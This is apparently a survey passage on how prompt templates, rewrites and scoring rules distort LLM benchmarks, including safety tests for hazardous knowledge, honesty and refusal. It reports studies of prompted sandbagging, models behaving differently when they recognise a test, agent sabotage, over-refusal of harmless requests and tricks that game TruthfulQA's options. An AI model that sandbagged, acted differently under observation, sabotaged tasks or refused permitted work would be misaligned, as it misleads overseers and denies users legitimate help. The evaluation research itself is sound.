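In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) tested 34 models on 130 harder problems from high-school mathematics and competitions. They rewrote each problem four times, changing the story and variable names but keeping the numbers and the answer. Accuracy fell for 28 of the 34 models. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B dropped from 75.4% to 63.8%, while GPT-5 lost only 0.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.2. Size was not the only factor, since Qwen3-32B lost 4.4 points and Qwen3-8B gained 1.8.

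One of the paper's examples shows how a faulty rewrite can lower scores. In the original problem, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same whether Denali added 4x dogs or took over x of Nate's, which gives x = 5. In the rewrite, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies, and Bob may give y signed copies to Alice.

Signed copies don't add to Alice's count of first editions. Read literally, the condition is therefore

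(16 + 4y)/12 = 16/(12 − y),

which gives y = 8, but the answer key still says 5. A model that reads the new story carefully could lose the mark. Kirtane and colleagues checked their rewrites by hand and missed this one, so part of the measured loss may come from the test.

At olympiad level, Štefánik and colleagues report some much larger drops. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the triangle problem described earlier fell from 100% to 60% after a rephrasing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on another problem fell from 60% to 30% after typing errors were added. All these figures are multiples of 10%, so each may be based on ten attempts. If so, a gap as wide as GPT-5.2's would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The results make it plausible that form matters more when a problem is near the limit of what a model can do, but they are selected examples, each from a single problem, so they don't show the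 average drop.

A small average drop can also hide versions of a problem that a model nearly always fails. Mondorf and colleagues' search for hard fillings, described earlier, produced a drop of 9.0% for Qwen 2.5 72B, compared with 2.2% for random fillings. For Llama 3.1 70B, the search produced a drop of only 2.3%, but accuracy was 42% on the hardest 5% of the versions it found. Random fillings are therefore better for estimating a typical score, while the search is better for finding out how badly a model can fail.

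### Prompt format and rigid scoring

Early studies of prompt format reported far larger swings than these. According to Golsefid, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that format changes that preserved meaning could move accuracy by up to 76 points on a single task. Hua and colleagues describe a case where relabelling the options from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

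Hua and colleagues then examined how much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other three were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o wrote the templates, which varied the instructions, the option labels and the way of requesting an answer.

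They scored the replies once with conventional rules and once with a model judge, which was given the question, the reference answer and the reply. Scores varied much less across templates with the judge, as the earlier Gemma-2 example showed.

They also measured how well the ranking of the models under one template matched the ranking under another, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1)),

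where K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8. The table shows the average over all pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Conventional rules | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
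| NarrativeQA (stories) | 4 mixed | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, the conventional program could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's, so a judge isn't always necessary. The problem on the other benchmarks was therefore the particular scoring rules, not automatic scoring in general.

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artifact of evaluation. That holds for much of the variation in average scores, but on GPQA Diamond the ranking of the four similar open models still depended heavily on the template, even with the judge. Including the three proprietary models raises the correlation between rankings to 0.90, probably because those models are clearly stronger and stay at the top.

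Some of the added stability may come from letting the model write before it answers, rather than from the change in scoring. On the multiple-choice tests, the conventional method compared the probabilities of the options, which amounts to a direct answer, while the judge read a written reply that could include an explanation.

### What a model judge can hide

An average score can stay stable while many individual answers change, if the gains and losses cancel as in the earlier illustration. Hua and colleagues had people mark replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, whether the model was right depended on the template. The share was 12% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 48% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues nevertheless present the results as evidence that templates matter little.

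A question falls in this group if even one of the 12 templates gives a different result, so the chance that a single change of template alters the result is lower than the group's share of all questions. But the measure misses cases where a model switches from one wrong answer to another.

The judge can also add variation. On ARC-Challenge, Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores had a standard deviation across templates of 0.5 points when GPT-4o mini judged its replies, and 2.0 points when it judged them itself. The other models' figures barely depended on the judge. An evaluator who used only Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge could have mistaken the larger variation for a weakness in the model being tested.

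A judge that accepts any correct wording also no longer measures whether a model follows the requested format. That is appropriate for a test of scientific knowledge, but the score would mislead a company whose software has to parse the answer, because a correct reply is useless to the company if the software can't parse it.

### Scores, rankings and noise

A template can affect a benchmark by moving every model's score, by helping some models more than others, or by changing scores in ways that average out. A simple equation separates these effects:

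score = ability + shift + interaction + noise.

The shift is the template's effect on every model's score equally, so it doesn't change the ranking. The interaction is the template's additional effect on a particular model's score, which can change the ranking. Noise from the choice of questions and from random sampling can also reorder models in a single run. Using more questions and repeated answers reduces this noise but doesn't remove the interaction.

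In Singh and colleagues' data, the shift on GSM-Symbolic variants was an average accuracy loss of 2.4 points. Losses ranged from 0.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 5.2 for GPT-5.1, and these differences between models combine interaction and noise. Showing models multiple-choice options produces a much larger shift, generally raising large models' scores by 30 to 40 points.

An interaction between model and template is more likely to change the ranking when the models' scores are close. On ARC-Challenge with a model judge, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 82.6% and Ministral 83.5%, and each model's score varied by about one point across templates, so their order could easily reverse. Gemma-2 was more than four points ahead of Qwen2, and both models' scores varied by about half a point, so variation of that size would not reverse their order.

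For small models, the evidence supports all three effects. Some lost about ten points from rewording alone, and moving the correct option changed one model's accuracy by more than 50 points. Kirtane and colleagues found that OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B fell from 19th place to 27th while Qwen3-8B rose from 17th to 12th. Some of that movement is noise, because eight models scored between 83% and 87% on the original questions, and a score of 83% on 130 questions has a standard error of about three points.

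The scores of large models that don't use long reasoning mostly shift modestly. Paraphrasing lowered the scores of GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B by about one point each, and GSM-Symbolic variants lowered them by a little over three. These losses are too similar to change the two models' ranking unless their scores were already close.

Reasoning models do slightly better on average, but longer reasoning doesn't reliably increase their advantage. GPT-5.1 lost 2.2 points on GSM-Symbolic variants with minimal reasoning and 5.2 with medium. In Kirtane and colleagues' test, the five highest-scoring models stayed in the same order, but GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro shrank from 1.6 points to 0.6. The original scores had standard errors of about 1.5 points, so neither lead is large enough to show which model is better.

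### What evaluators should disclose

Evaluators should publish the exact model version, the reasoning setting and the full prompt, including any worked examples. Długosz and colleagues could not reproduce some of the GSM-Symbolic scores, and one model's score on the original problems differed by 22 points. They suspect that the model versions had changed, because Mirzadeh and colleagues had not recorded which ones they used.

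The scoring rule matters as much as the prompt. The evaluator should describe it, report the share of replies it could not parse, and check a sample by hand. If a model judges the replies, a second judge can reveal problems like the one with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Researchers who build a test from rewritten problems should also state whether they picked the rewrites at random or selected the hard ones.

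Results from several templates are more useful than one score if the evaluator reports the spread and flip rate as well as the average. The evaluator should also repeat one template as a baseline and publish each model's answer to every question so that others can run paired tests. If the gap between two models' scores is smaller than the variation in that gap across templates, the evaluator should report that the test can't rank them.

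## How far do template artifacts distort safety benchmarks?

Template artifacts make models look more dangerous on some safety tests and safer on others. On multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, clues in the answer options raise scores, so a model seems to know more than it does. Similar clues can make a model seem more honest. A refusal test full of alarming words can make a model seem better at declining harmful requests. Researchers have measured these effects carefully on only a few tests.

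### Hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP, the best-known public test of hazardous knowledge. It has 4,157 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous information, its writers asked about related knowledge, such as facts someone would need to learn first. Li and colleagues say a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. But a model with a high score may still be unable to help, because it may not be able to combine the facts into a plan.

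Researchers also use WMDP to test unlearning, which means altering a trained model to remove certain knowledge. Complete unlearning should lower the score to chance (25%). If the model can still use clues in the questions to pick correct answers, its score stays higher, and the unlearning looks less complete than it is.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions. When they showed models only the answer choices, without the question, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.81%). If their successes had been independent, the number would have been about 179, so the models tended to succeed on the same questions. Removing those 405 left the 868 questions of WMDP-Bio Robust.

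The researchers used this set to test whether filtering training data keeps knowledge out of a model. They filtered documents about dual-use biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The strong filter removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final phase it kept documents that a classifier had classified as harmless.

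| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

The filtered models score about 15 or 16 points above chance on the full test, which suggests that a good deal of knowledge remains, but only 9 or 10 points above chance on the robust questions. The choice of questions matters much less when the filtered models are compared with the unfiltered one. Filtering removed 42% to 46% of the above-chance score on the full test and 47% to 51% on the robust questions. The shortcuts therefore affect estimates of how much knowledge is left more than judgments of whether filtering worked.

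The label "shortcut" is also too strong for many of the 405 questions. Filtering lowered accuracy on them by 17 to 24 points, compared with about 9 points on the robust questions. A clue such as length should work just as well after filtering, so the models must have been using biological knowledge to answer some of these questions, perhaps by recognising which option states a fact. Leaving these questions out therefore removes some real evidence along with the artifact.

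Filtering might also have lowered scores by removing multiple-choice questions from the training data. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 additional multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points on the robust questions, so the gap between them remained.

The researchers also ran a test in which the model never sees a list of options. They selected 1,076 questions that make sense without one, computed the probability of each possible answer separately, adjusted for length, and took the most probable. The filtered models scored at chance. The format also affected whether filtering looked stronger than circuit breaking, a method that retrains a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal states. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice test and slightly worse on this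 one.

Training a model on false information can even raise its multiple-choice score. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers to make them wrong, hoping that training on them would further suppress the filtered models' knowledge. Instead, the training often raised those models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit clues in the answer options.

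Benchmark results also depend on how a program reads the model's answer. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) compares choosing the most probable letter with choosing the most probable option text. When researchers retrained an unlearned model to recover what it had lost, its accuracy returned to the original level under the letter rule but not under the text rule. An evaluator using the letter rule would conclude that unlearning had only hidden the knowledge, while one using the text rule would conclude that much of it was gone. Few studies can settle such disagreements with open questions because, as *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) points out, research on removing capabilities has mostly used multiple choice.

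Some of the score that remains after unlearning reflects real knowledge. Unlearning methods usually work from a supplied set of texts to be forgotten. *SHRED* (2026) searched these texts for long words from WMDP's correct answers and found a match for only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. The figure for biology was 92.9%, but many matches were coincidental. A model may therefore keep answering correctly because the method never targeted the relevant knowledge.

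A model told to do badly on a multiple-choice test may favour a particular answer position rather than choose answers because their content is wrong. Cacioli's *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports this behaviour in one of three small models.

### Honesty

In the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, each question has one correct option and four or five wrong ones, many of which paraphrase each other. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), a post by Alex Turner about work with Mark Kurzeja, describes a simple decision tree that exploits this pattern without using the question.

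Suppose the options are "Your hair grows back thicker", "The new hair is thicker", "Your hair grows back darker" and "Nothing about your hair changes". The first two mean the same thing, and only one option can be correct, so both must be wrong. Of the remaining two, the last is the odd one out, because the other three all describe a change. The tree combines these two tricks and in theory scores 79.6%. When Turner had a language model carry out the steps, the model scored about 67% because it did not always apply the tricks correctly.

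TruthfulQA's developers replied in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* with a version that pairs one correct answer with one wrong answer. They argue that models had not exploited the old version much, because nearly all of them scored higher on the new one, which has no extra options to give clues. But guesses are also more likely to be right when there are only two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% with two options and 68% with five. Clues in the old version could therefore have raised scores by several points and still left them lower than on the new version.

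The new version also contains clues to the correct answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's wording, including its length and how much it hedges. Without access to the questions, the classifier was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the signal came from negation. According to the project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

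That difference is partly legitimate, because "No" is often the right reply to a misconception. But it would also make a model that leans towards "No" whatever the question, as several models did on moral dilemmas, look more truthful than it is.

To reduce these clues, Namjoo and colleagues removed answer pairs until the six features were barely better than chance, leaving 476 of the 790 pairs. Fourteen open-weight models ranked in nearly the same order on the shorter test as on the full one (rank correlation 0.915). This is some reassurance about the rankings, though two tests that share 476 questions would agree closely in any case. The comparison doesn't show how much the clues raise every model's score.

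Other honesty tests have larger leaks. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, a test of whether models can spot invented answers, the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. The six features separate them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.973. Another test, HaluBench, has the same flaw, and 10,000 of its 14,900 examples come from HaluEval.

The clues do more harm when developers train on these tests. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on TruthfulQA, then tested them on new questions in which the false answer had the features that usually mark a true one. A classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B was right 26.7% of the time, far below chance. Training on the 476 cleaned pairs raised its accuracy to 45.0%. A developer who used the original classifier to check a model's honesty would approve many false statements worded as careful denials.

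### Refusal

Refusal tests give a model harmful requests and count how many it declines. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) analysed the wording of two widely used sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. The most frequent words and phrases included "steal" and "without getting caught", which make the harmful purpose obvious. They argue that people with bad intentions rarely write this way. Refusals can depend on a request's wording as well as on what it asks for, so if they are right, a high refusal rate on these sets makes a model look safer than it would be in use.

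The sets also contain many near-duplicate requests. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, where 1 means identical, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of a GSM8K sample of the same size. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, at 16%, but that was still more than four times the rate in a matching GSM8K sample. If AdvBench's 520 requests came in groups of four with a correlation of 0.8 within each group, they would be equivalent to only about 153 independent requests under the earlier formula for related questions.

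Alarming words can also cause the opposite error, in which a model refuses a harmless request. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers trained a model on 256 harmful requests with replies that explained the problem. They included an explicit refusal only when the request contained a chosen word, such as "money" or "shoot", which was the case for 51 or so requests. The model then answered fewer harmless requests containing that word, while its behaviour on other requests hardly changed. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) similarly attributes such errors to models learning to associate refusal with the harmless wording around a harmful request. These words are not strictly templates, but they work in much the same way as the familiar sentence patterns discussed earlier.

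Researchers disagree about how much alarming words matter. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a request's harmfulness influences refusal far more than alarming words do, and that these words mainly affect harmless requests.

A test made up only of harmful requests can't distinguish a model that recognises harm from one that refuses too readily. It has the same weakness as a yes/no test on which every correct answer is No. Adding harmless requests that contain the same alarming words helps to separate the two kinds of model.

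### What a refusal score measures

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford, averages five benchmarks into one score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether four of its datasets measure a single attribute, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of them, models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, and almost every model passed almost every item. These three can still be used to identify an unusually weak model, but they can hardly be used to rank the others. Only HarmBench, with an average of 67%, had enough variation to analyse.

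The researchers used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In its simplest form here, the chance that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ converts log-odds into a probability, θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates models. If HarmBench measures one attribute, a single θ for each model should predict its results about as well as several would.

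A single θ predicted results less well than separate values for different kinds of request. The researchers fitted the equations to 80% of the results from 81 models on 398 items and predicted the rest. The best version with one θ gave the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of about 72%. A version with separate values for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text reached about 77%. The copyright values differed most from the other two, probably because reproducing a text depends on whether the model has memorised it.

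Without the copyright items, using separate values for direct and embedded requests raised the average probability only from about 75% to 76%. The increase appeared in all five random splits of the data, but Stewart and colleagues don't treat it as proof of two distinct attributes. Most of HarmBench's problem therefore comes from mixing different kinds of content, and only a small part may come from the form of the request.

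The mixture can still mislead someone who compares developers. Among models with the same overall refusal score, those from OpenAI and Anthropic performed differently on 13 items. When the researchers matched models separately on each kind of request, only one such item remained. With only 21 and 11 models in the two groups, the analysis may have missed real differences. The results also depend on the two language models that judged the replies, and the researchers did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring method.

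### Do safety tests agree with each other?

If two tests measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Among the rest, capability tests of the same concept agreed fairly well, but safety tests often did not. Many pairs of tests for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content had correlations near or below zero.

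Good tests can agree weakly because a word such as "bias" covers several different things. But the tests' design also explained part of the pattern of agreement. Desai and colleagues estimated how far a shared concept and a shared scoring format each predicted that two tests of reasoning, comprehension or refusal would rank models alike. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they reduced format to two categories, tests marked by a language model and all others, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. For example, the rankings from a multiple-choice refusal test were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests with written replies.

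The same problem appeared in tests of bias. A test's results for gender were closer to its own results for race than to another test's results for gender. These comparisons can't fully separate format from concept, since tests of one concept often share a format, but they are a good reason not to rely on a single test.

The clearest case is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The correct choice is "Not answerable". A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests. A more capable model can therefore look less biased because it reasons better. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for new commercial models.

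The same test can also produce different scores when its format changes. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) cites a study by Gringras in which switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions shifted safety scores by 5% to 20%.

### Can a recognisable test change behaviour?

A model might behave better when it recognises a test, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, told 35 open models that a grader would assess their replies, and average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2%. Telling the models that the situation was real lowered compliance slightly more, to 12.2%, so the idea of being tested may not be the cause. Layout is a separate cue. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe to tell benchmark questions from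 ordinary chat in Llama 3.1 8B. It labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests once they were put into a benchmark format, but none of the requests from AdvBench or HarmBench, because it was detecting a layout that those refusal tests don't use. Models can recognise tests in other ways, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of this in GPT-5.2 roughly 100 to 1,000 times more often in traditional alignment tests than in real use. But for most of the safety tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model mentioned being tested about as often as it did in real use. Artificial tests can also make models look worse. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to near zero.

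### Which conclusions survive?

Results that may make a model look safer than it is need retesting most, because a developer could release a model based on them. They include near-perfect refusal rates on AdvBench and on the three saturated HELM datasets, claims of low bias based on BBQ accuracy, and honesty scores from HaluEval or HaluBench. A better refusal test would remove duplicates, report each kind of harm separately and add harmless requests with similar wording. Claims about a model's moral values also need retesting if they come from a single yes/no format.

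Estimates of how much hazardous knowledge remains after unlearning also need rechecking, although clues in the WMDP benchmark usually make them too high. Evaluators should compare results with an unaltered model and score answers both with and without a list of options. Rankings of unlearning methods are unreliable if they are based only on the probabilities that models assign to the letters A to D.

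The finding that filtering the training data reduces hazardous biological knowledge still holds. Accuracy fell on both the shortcut and the robust questions, extra practice with the format did not close the gap, and the filtered models scored at chance without a list of options. TruthfulQA's ranking of models also seems broadly sound, even if the scores are too high. On HarmBench, closed models passed 77.6% of items on average and open ones 50.7%. That gap is too wide for a few oddly worded items to explain, and Stewart and colleagues found no item on which the two groups differed once they had matched models on overall score. But we can't tell from it which kinds of harmful request account for the difference.
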